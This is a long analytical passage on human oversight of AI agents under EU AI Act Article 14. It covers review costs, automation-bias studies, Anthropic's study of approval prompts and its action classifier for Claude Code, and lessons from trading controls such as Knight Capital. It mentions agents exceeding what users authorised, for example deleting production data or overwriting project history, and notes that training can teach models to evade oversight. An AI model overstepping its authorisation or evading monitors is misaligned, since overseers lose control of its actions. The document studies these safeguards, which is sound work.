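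Irreversible actions are the main reason to require approval. Nannini and colleagues argue that review afterwards is not enough if an action can't be undone and this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They give emails to third parties as an example of an irreversible action. The provider decides in its risk assessment whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so not every irreversible action needs approval. For the recruitment agent, a wrong calendar entry is easy to correct and an undeserved interview wastes an hour, but a wrongly rejected candidate may lose the job because the employer may fill the post before anyone finds the error.

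A provider can also make some actions easier to reverse. If rejection emails wait in an outbox for 24 hours, a recruiter can withdraw one without approving them all. The delay does little harm in hiring, but it only helps if someone checks the outbox.

Privacy law may require more than Article 14 does. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions, with further safeguards, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An employer would need one of these exceptions to let the agent reject thousands of applicants with no human involvement. Otherwise, a recruiter has to consider each rejection seriously and be able to change it.

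### What each form costs

The table uses an assumed cost of €35 for an hour of a recruiter's time, including the employer's contributions, which is close to the EU average of €33.50 that Eurostat reported for 2024. A full-time recruiter works 168 hours a month, or 21 eight-hour days. The agent rejects 70% of its 10,000 applicants, as in the earlier example. All the times per item are assumptions.

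| Method | Hours a month | Full-time staff | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by hand, 10 minutes per application | 1,667 | 9.9 | €58,300 |
| Approving all 120,000 actions, 30 seconds each | 1,000 | 6.0 | €35,000 |
| Reviewing all 10,000 outcomes, 3 minutes each | 500 | 3.0 | €17,500 |
| Approving the 7,000 rejections, 3 minutes each | 350 | 2.1 | €12,250 |
| Reviewing a 5% sample of outcomes, 3 minutes each | 25 | 0.15 | €875 |

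Approving every action takes six minutes per application, so it saves labour only if screening by hand takes longer. Most of that time would go on steps that need little judgment, such as opening a file or looking up a calendar. Reviewing outcomes takes less time and lets the recruiter see the whole case, but it too saves labour only if it is faster than screening by hand. An employer whose recruiters now spend two minutes on each application needs 333 hours of their time a month. It would need more staff if they had to spend three minutes checking each of the agent's outcomes.

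Reviewing every outcome would cost €210,000 a year, more than twice the hypothetical €100,000 compliance budget used earlier. The employer would pay this rather than the provider, so a study of providers' compliance costs could miss it completely. Providers also have a reason to choose oversight measures that cost them little and leave the work to their customers.

The hourly rate could also be higher. According to *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026), some companies dismissed senior staff to pay for AI and now hire them back as contractors to supervise it, often at higher rates. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for how common this is. At €70 an hour, every cost in the table would double.

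### What a sample misses

The 5% sample costs a twentieth as much as full review, but it leaves most errors in place. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects *k* applicants in a month. A reviewer checks a random share *s* of all outcomes and spots a fraction *d* of the errors among them. The reviewer then catches any one wrongful rejection with probability *sd* and misses it with probability 1 − *sd*. If the cases are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *sd*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of catching at least one is:

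P = 1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ

For a 5% sample and 20 wrongful rejections, a reviewer who spots 90% of the errors has a 60% chance of catching at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.9)²⁰ = 1 − 0.955²⁰ ≈ 0.60

A reviewer who spots half of them has a 40% chance:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)²⁰ = 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

In an average month, the better reviewer finds 0.9 of the 20 wrongful rejections and the other finds 0.5, so more than 19 applicants stay rejected unless finding an error leads to a wider search. If the reviewer traces an error to misread licence numbers, a search of the log could find the other affected applicants, but such a search is possible only if the errors have something in common.

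Reviewers will probably find a persistent fault eventually. Over six months, with 120 wrongful rejections, the reviewer who spots half of the wrongful rejections they check has a 95% chance of catching at least one. To have the same chance within one month, that reviewer would have to check about 28% of outcomes, which would take 139 hours and cost about €4,900.

The employer can improve the odds without spending more by sampling only rejections, since it wants to find people who were wrongly rejected. The same 500 checks then cover 7.1% of rejections, and the chance of catching at least one error rises from 40% to 52%. However, these checks can't detect unsuitable people whom the agent recommends for interview.

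The formula is too optimistic when one cause makes every error equally hard to see. If the recruiter's screen shows "no valid licence" but not the number the agent looked up, even a careful reviewer may approve every mistaken rejection. Then *d* is close to zero for this fault, and a larger sample barely helps, whereas showing the scanned licence beside the number would help more.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

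The value of *d* matters as much as the sample size, and research on automation bias suggests that *d* can be low. Researchers have tested approval prompts for a coding agent on 1,053 people, but the evidence closest to hiring comes from fields other than software.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. The sample was small and wrong suggestions were unusually common, but the participants were professionals doing a familiar task.

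If recruiters spotted only 20% of the agent errors they reviewed, checking a 5% sample would give them an 18% chance of catching at least one of the 20 wrongful rejections. Reviewing every outcome would cost €17,500 and find only four of them.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Participants followed severely biased recommendations in up to about 90% of cases. They were online volunteers with nothing at stake, so experienced recruiters might have followed them less often.

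A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre gives less reason to expect that. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues gave 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany AI advice on hiring or lending decisions. The professionals were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is particularly hard to see one case at a time, because each rejection can look reasonable even if the pattern across hundreds does not.

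Reviewers may also use AI to do the checking. McClune cites a September report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded conversations for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A second model can be a useful check if the employer chooses and tests it, but an employer whose reviewers secretly use one isn't getting the human judgement it is paying for.

An employer can measure *d* instead of guessing it. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces wrong outputs to test whether users notice. The employer could mix 20 invented applications with known errors into each month's reviews, which would take an hour. If the recruiters catch 12, *d* is about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.11. The invented cases should resemble real faults, and the software must keep them out of the email system.

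Such tests would also give regulators something to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that authorities can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against defined thresholds, but that effective oversight is harder to test with traditional methods. Regulators could measure the catch rate on planted errors, but nobody has yet decided what rate is good enough.

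### Who takes the blame

Making people responsible for catching errors may be unfair if they often miss them. Fink's legal analysis of Article 14, as Nannini and colleagues summarise it, warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. It also warns that other safeguards may weaken as human oversight intensifies. For example, a provider could leave a known fault in the licence check because a recruiter is supposed to catch it.

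The overseer can be blamed when an automated system fails, as happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had criticised both the driver, who was looking at a phone, and Uber's safety practices, including its failure to guard against inattention. The case is only a partial example of Fink's problem, because the driver could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Uber had designed a job that required constant attention to a system that rarely needed intervention.

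The AI Act and the GDPR give the recruiter some protection by placing their duties on the provider and the employer, but neither law prevents the employer from disciplining the recruiter. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's online forum, argues that an organisation should be able to reconstruct what the reviewer saw, which model version made the recommendation and whether intervention was possible. With such a record, a recruiter could show that the screen had hidden the misread licence number.

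The main reply to Fink's objection is that overseers do better under better conditions. Article 26 already requires employers to give them competence, training, authority and support, and there is some evidence for each:

- Experience or training: the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong. In the CV experiment, an implicit-association test beforehand increased choices that went against racial stereotypes by 13%.
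- Authority and information: De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose software had displayed some incorrect risk scores because of a glitch. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They could override the software and had other information about each family.
- Time: Rastogi and colleagues, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), found that people given more time for a decision were less anchored to the AI's prediction.

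Accountability can help too. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a flight simulation made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This suggests that removing all personal responsibility would be a mistake, though it does not justify blaming people for errors they could not have seen.

These studies show that conditions affect how well oversight works, but not that any affordable combination of them makes it reliable. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The hotline study is encouraging partly because the staff had information from outside the software, which a recruiter who sees only the agent's summary does not have.

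Work targets can also keep reviewers from using their formal authority to overrule an agent. A recruiter who has three minutes per case must finish 160 in an eight-hour day. If overruling the agent takes ten extra minutes, because the recruiter has to reread the CV and write down reasons, 16 overrides put them two hours and 40 minutes behind. McClune similarly complains that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, but the systems penalise that person. An employer could reduce the penalty by excluding overrides from speed targets.

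Longer reviews can be a better use of money than larger samples. Suppose a reviewer spots 20% of errors in three minutes and 50% in six (both rates are invented). Doubling the review time raises the monthly chance of catching a wrongful rejection from 18% to 40%, while doubling the sample, which costs the same, raises it only to 33%.

### Pausing only where it matters

Firms already limit how many steps their agents take without a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies, found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge, which helps to explain the short runs. The survey is a year old and agents can now work for much longer, so the typical limit has probably risen. It also did not measure how many errors people catch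 when they intervene.

A ten-step limit would stop the recruitment agent just before step 11, when it sends its email. That is a good place to pause, but only by coincidence. If the provider added one step near the beginning, the same limit would stop the agent before its calendar lookup, where a person has little to decide. The provider should therefore place pauses based on the consequences of the next step, not the number of steps taken.

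*Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), another post on the Commission's forum, proposes scoring the risk of every action and sending only a small share to people, much as banks screen card payments. It also recommends attaching a measure of uncertainty to each score so that doubtful cases reach a person too. If 1% of the recruitment agent's actions needed three minutes each, the reviews would take 60 hours a month and cost €2,100. Sirkkavaara promotes an open-source tool for this and gives no results from hiring. A commenter, Remy Wehrung, objects that the more basic question is why the agent had permission to take risky actions at all. The provider can apply this point to rejection emails by removing the agent's power to send them without approval, which makes a risk score unnecessary for them.

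Nannini and colleagues propose a way to keep one pending decision from stopping the whole agent. Software traces which later actions need the result of the held action and suspends only those. Suppose the register has no match for the nurse's licence and a recruiter must investigate. The agent can still compare the nurse's experience with the job description and look up free interview times. The score, the reasons, the ranking, the recommendation, the email and the final update have to wait. Once the recruiter answers, the software checks the waiting actions again before running them, because the interview slot may no longer be free.

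One missing score can affect every other candidate's place in the ranking. The agent could rank the others provisionally, but it should not reject anyone whose place depends on the pending result. The provider also has to enforce the hold outside the language model, for example by having the email system block any rejection that a recruiter has not approved. Nannini and colleagues warn that training can teach models to evade oversight even when their instructions forbid it. They describe a design for the selective hold but do not report testing it.

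Selective holds reduce waiting, but recruiters still have to do the reviews. Spending more time on doubtful cases and less on the rest saves more. Suppose 1,000 of the 7,000 monthly rejections involve a failed licence check or a score close to the cut-off, including 10 of the 20 wrongful rejections. Recruiters spend six minutes on each doubtful case and spot 70% of the errors, then spend one minute on each of the others and spot 20%. This takes 200 hours, costs €7,000 and finds nine wrongful rejections on average. Spending three minutes on every rejection and spotting half the errors would find ten, for €12,250. These detection rates are invented, and an employer would have to measure its own with planted errors. One minute may also be too short to count as real human involvement under the GDPR, and longer reviews would raise the cost.

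## Whether people catch dangerous actions in Claude Code's approval prompts

The AI company Anthropic used planted errors in a large-scale test of how well people check the approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Coding is not on the high-risk list, so Claude Code did not have to satisfy Article 14, but the results matter to any provider that plans to rely on people approving an agent's actions one at a time.

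### How the agent asked and what developers answered

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in March 2026 Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command (an instruction to the operating system). The developer saw the command and allowed or refused it. Developers could also write rules that allowed certain commands without a prompt, click "don't ask again", or switch the prompts off.

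Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of approval prompts by mid-2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

As users gained experience, they also moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

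Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. But the rate alone does not prove this. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they read plans more carefully. However, a developer may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. Neither rate measures how many dangerous commands people approve.

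### One planted command per session

To measure whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the answers with the decisions of its action classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action.

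The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
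| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The standard error of each percentage is only about one point, so chance cannot explain the gap.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A person who sees only the same short prompt is therefore a weak backup for a classifier.

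Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to see it late, which would exaggerate the decline.

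Other research also points to habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people reviewing code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. Between each reviewer's early and late reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think growing workload explains this pattern better than justified trust alone.

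*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so warning people about the risks may not be enough.

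*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live production database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

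These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what proportion of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose, hypothetically, that the systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual-approval sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 classifier sessions. There would then be 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the classifier. The classifier would do worse than manual approval if the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. If they flagged its sessions less often than manual ones, its advantage would be larger than reported. Neither figure includes harm in unflagged sessions.

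Developers also choose their own mode. Those who work on live systems may keep the prompts because a mistake there would be serious, which would raise the manual figure even if their reviews were good. But sessions with the classifier tend to run longer, so more can go wrong in them, and this biases the comparison against the classifier. The production data are consistent with the experiment but are much weaker evidence that the classifier prevents harm.

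### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that can run longer without stopping. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database was at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. Real stakes would probably raise the 13.6%, but the study does not show by how much.

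In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent commentary, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour. Willison also points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. Anthropic did commission some outside testing, and the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it fixed some of the weaknesses reported by the AI safety firm Apollo Research. Outside researchers, including Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found many more misses when the user's request did not make clear what the agent was allowed to change.

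Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026. By November it was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's documentation. However, sessions still start with prompts at organisations with settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study supports replacing routine prompts, but it does not show that a classifier is better than a careful expert who checks a few important actions.

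### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Actions that only read information run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review them afterwards. Most other actions go through two stages:

1. A fast first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking.
2. If it flags an action, a second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

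The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

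| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through. The 17% is about nine cases, with a standard error of roughly five points, so the true rate could be below 10% or above 25%. The figures also come from an earlier version that used an older model. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

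The recruitment agent would need a different classifier. Claude Code's version checks whether an action goes beyond what the user authorised, and an employer that uses an agent to reject applicants has authorised rejection emails. The classifier also does not receive tool results. In the misread-licence case, it would receive the agent's lookup of a number, but not the CV the number came from or the register's response. It would probably allow the wrongful rejection. A similar classifier could still stop the agent from deleting candidates' records or emailing everyone on a list, but it would not make the agent's judgement of nurses fairer.

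### What automatic checks cost and who pays

Each check sends the proposed action and part of the session's record to a model. This adds a short delay and uses tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. The two-stage design saves money because most actions need only the one-word answer, and the second stage can reuse nearly all the text the first has processed. Anthropic says the checks add a small number of tokens per action but does not publish an average.

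Since 7 August, Anthropic has not charged customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the checks. It planned to extend this to Enterprise and API customers within about a month. According to the November documentation, separate classifier requests still count towards those customers' usage, including when they reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Newer versions increasingly have the server check actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests, so there are no separate requests to pay for.

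A company that builds its own recruitment agent and classifier would pay for every check. Four of the agent's 12 actions have lasting effects: filing the candidate's details, changing the ranking, sending the email and updating the record. Checking those four for 10,000 applications a month would take 40,000 checks. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per check and $3 per million tokens, this would cost $600 a month, a small fraction of the €35,000 estimated earlier for recruiters to approve every action. If the 0.4% rate of false blocks carried over from coding, the classifier would also stop 160 harmless actions a month, and someone would have to deal with those the agent could not work around.

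The company would also have to measure the error rates for hiring. It would need a set of real or realistic bad actions to do that, and even Anthropic had only 52 real ones. The measurement may cost a small provider more than the tokens.

The benefit is harder to estimate. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users who adopted the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project). These users chose to adopt it, so they may already have been more productive or had work that suited long unattended runs. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality.

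The time people spend answering prompts could explain only part of such a gain. Even 200 prompts a day at ten seconds each would take 33 minutes, or 7% of an eight-hour day. The rest would have to come from agents that keep working while the developer is away, or from differences between the users. Anthropic could separate these two effects by randomly assigning similar teams to the two modes.

### Whether a classifier counts as oversight by people

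Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings. The legal question is therefore whether a classifier can be part of that oversight or is only a safeguard that runs before it.

A classifier that blocks dangerous actions and passes doubtful ones to a recruiter could arguably count as oversight under the EU AI Act, which allows oversight measures built into the system. *Recital 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and mechanisms that help a person decide "if, when and how to intervene". Blocking dangerous actions fits the first description, and passing doubtful ones to the recruiter fits the second.

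Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and approving prompts without reading them is not effective oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that rubber-stamping outputs is not meaningful oversight, and that good monitoring can protect people better than a formal human step in every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. On this view, a provider that replaced thousands of ignored prompts with a classifier and a few well-informed reviews would comply better.

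The case against relies on other parts of the same article. A classifier does not give the people in charge any of the abilities listed in the European Commission's text, such as interpreting the output correctly. If it allows 99% of actions without telling the recruiter, the recruiter may know less about the agent than before. The classifier is an AI model that makes mistakes, so someone has to oversee it too.

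Article 14 also describes oversight as aimed particularly at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". This suggests that technical safeguards belong mainly under the rules on risk management and robustness, and that people deal with what the safeguards miss. Punzi and colleagues' checklist for recruitment systems asks whether a human remains in control of individual decisions. A lawyers' commentary, In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, gives a looser example, in which the overseers of a system that decides on pay rises check that the results stay within a set level of parity, without examining individual decisions.

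The more convincing reading is that a classifier can support human oversight but cannot replace it. The article allows automatic measures, but a person must have each of the abilities it lists. A provider could therefore use a classifier to decide which actions reach a recruiter, as long as people set its rules, can see what it allowed and blocked, regularly check a sample of both, and can overrule it or stop the agent. The classifier would also have to perform well enough for the risk involved. Anthropic's figures cover coding, so they are not evidence of how well a classifier would perform in hiring.

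This interpretation could be wrong. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements, and no court has yet applied Article 14 to an agent's classifier. Privacy law is a further limit, because a rejection that only a model has checked may still be a decision based solely on automated processing.

After repeated blocks in an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. In an unattended run, the blocked action does not happen, but the agent keeps working. A recruitment agent would usually run unattended on a server, so its provider would have to build a queue for blocked actions and make sure a recruiter reviewed it. Claude Code also supports rules that require approval for particular actions whatever the classifier decides, and a provider could apply one to rejection emails.

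### Reviewing the plan instead of each step

Approving a plan is another way to reduce the number of prompts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches the task and writes a plan, which the user can edit, approve or reject before the agent changes any code. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users tend to want to exercise their judgement. The 39% rejection rate supports the claim that people engage with plans. It doesn't show that they notice dangerous ones, because the commands in the study of 1,053 testers were planted in approval prompts, not in plans.

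Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop a broader version of the idea. Before the agent starts, the person responsible sets rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards that person inspects the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the rules for the next run. For the hospital, a recruiter could approve one set of rules per vacancy:

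- the agent scores candidates only on the criteria in the job description;
- it never recommends rejection because of a failed licence check until a recruiter has compared the number with the original document;
- it stops if it has recommended rejecting more than 80% of applicants after the first 100.

Reading and correcting such a plan might take half an hour per vacancy. The second rule would have caught the misread licence only if someone had foreseen that kind of error. Baum and colleagues identify four places where the approach can fail. In hiring, the rules may omit something important, the software may translate them badly, the agent may break them, or the person inspecting the results may miss the problem.

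Plan approval also faces a legal objection, because Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, and a recruiter approves the plan before the agent acts. Baum and colleagues reply that an agent's operation includes setting the rules, acting and inspecting the results, and that the stopping conditions bring a person back during the run. They say this arguably satisfies Article 14. But they present plan approval as an addition to intervention during the run, so a provider that offered only plan approval could not rely on their argument.

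Stating the limits clearly also helps the classifier. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added a sentence to each request specifying which items the agent could change, for example only files belonging to a particular person and project. Claude Code's classifier then wrongly blocked 2% of a set of permitted actions, down from 42%, and also missed far fewer forbidden ones. When three coding agents each repeated 128 tasks with these limits, none of them proposed a forbidden action. The limits were complete because Yang and colleagues derived them from the correct answers, whereas a recruiter writing rules for a new vacancy would probably leave gaps.

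The provider also has to make sure the limits stay in force. Claude Code's classifier takes account of boundaries that a user states in conversation, but it rereads them from the session's record at each check, so a boundary can be lost if the agent shortens a long record and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action. The provider of a recruitment agent should write such a rule for every limit in an approved plan that software can enforce.

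## Logging and supervision in algorithmic trading

Long before AI agents existed, securities firms were supervising software that acts too fast for a person to approve each action. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, and sends the order to an exchange, often many times a second. Because nobody could review each order first, regulators require firms to test the software, set automatic limits on it, monitor it and be able to stop it.

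### The EU rules for trading algorithms

The main EU requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since 3 January 2018. The table pairs them with possible counterparts for the recruitment agent.

| Control | What a trading firm must do | Possible counterpart in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the algorithm away from live systems, and have a designated person authorise its release | Run invented applications, and have a named manager approve each version |
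| Limited launch | Cap the securities, orders, positions and exchanges involved | Start with one vacancy |
| Check before each order | Block orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and cap the number of messages | Block emails to anyone who has not applied, and cap the number sent per hour |
| Monitoring | Have the trader and an independent risk team watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds | Send alerts to the recruiter and to someone outside the hiring team |
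| Stop function | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Pause the agent and hold all unsent emails |
| Yearly review | Reassess every algorithm, and test the systems at twice the highest message volume of the past six months | Repeat the tests at twice the busiest month's volume |

After an algorithm has applied the same strategy a set number of times, the system must also switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm may override a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has verified the override and a designated person has authorised it. By contrast, many Claude Code users had written standing rules that allowed almost any command.

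Firms that use high-frequency techniques must record every order immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for logs. The regulation prescribes the fields and their formats, whereas Article 12 of the AI Act has no such list for hiring systems. One field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. The time format allows microseconds, and a separate regulation on business clocks, 2017/574, sets how many decimal places a firm must fill in.

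Trading firms must also compare their own logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and other partners. The same check is useful for AI agents. If the agent's log shows 300 rejection emails and the mail server's log shows 340, someone should find out where the other 40 came from.

Most of the testing duties in the trading rules do not apply to an algorithm that only recommends trades for people to carry out. The AI Act is stricter in this respect, because it treats a recruitment agent as high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

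### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading system without working limits can do damage quickly, as the US broker Knight Capital found on 1 August 2012. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the failure. According to its order, Knight's automated router was handling 212 small customer orders when it began sending millions of orders to the market. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others, and lost over $460 million.

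A known coding defect left Knight Capital's router unable to detect when it had filled an order, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, a law-school summary. The router therefore kept buying and selling, and made nearly 19,000 trades per customer order on average. Knight had a risk-monitoring tool, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case summary, explains that nobody had connected it to order entry. The firm could therefore exceed its own capital limits without stopping the orders, which continued while engineers looked for the fault.

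The SEC found that, before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error in the router. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. An agent's provider can make the same mistake by sending drift alarms to a shared inbox that nobody has to read.

The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have let most orders through. Knight needed a limit on the total traded or on repeated orders. Assuming for simplicity that the loss built up evenly, an automatic stop after five minutes would have kept it to about $51 million.

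Losses from a trading error pushed Knight Capital to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The firm also paid a $12 million fine, less than 3% of what the error had cost it, for breaking an existing US rule that required brokers to have controls against such errors. A legal duty to have controls is of little use if nobody checks that they work.

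### A shared record of every order

The SEC decided in 2012 that regulators needed a single record of orders across the US stock and options markets. The resulting database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), took another 12 years to complete. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and brokers report each order they create, pass on, change, cancel or execute. The database links their separate identifiers for the same order, so an investigator can follow it from firm to firm, much as a trace identifier connects the steps of an agent's run.

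An older system that regulators still use covers only completed trades, so it cannot reveal spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand. A hiring log that contains only final scores similarly leaves out the steps that led to them.

The CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected. The table gives the SEC's figures, except the last, which comes from the *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) of CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges run the database.

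| Estimate or budget | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | $248 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in May | $228 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in November | $188 million |
| First budget for 2026 | $156 million |
| 2026 budget, revised in March | $147 million |

Volume accounts for much of the difference. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. Price quotes for options grew especially fast, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

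Cloud computing fees per record fell between 2022 and 2024. They were $136 million for 109 trillion events in 2022 and $135 million for 154 trillion in 2024, according to figures from CAT LLC in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). That works out at $1.25 per million events in 2022 and $0.88 in 2024. The 2016 estimate works out at $3.82 per million records, but it covered all operating costs, not just the cloud. The SEC's error was much larger for the number of records than for the cost of handling each one.

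The recruitment agent's log is so cheap to keep that even a tenfold error in its estimated volume would hardly matter. The CAT is expensive because it combines a whole market's records and regulators need to search them quickly. The AI Act doesn't create a central store of logs, but if legislators later wanted one for hiring agents, the CAT would be a good reason to estimate volumes cautiously.

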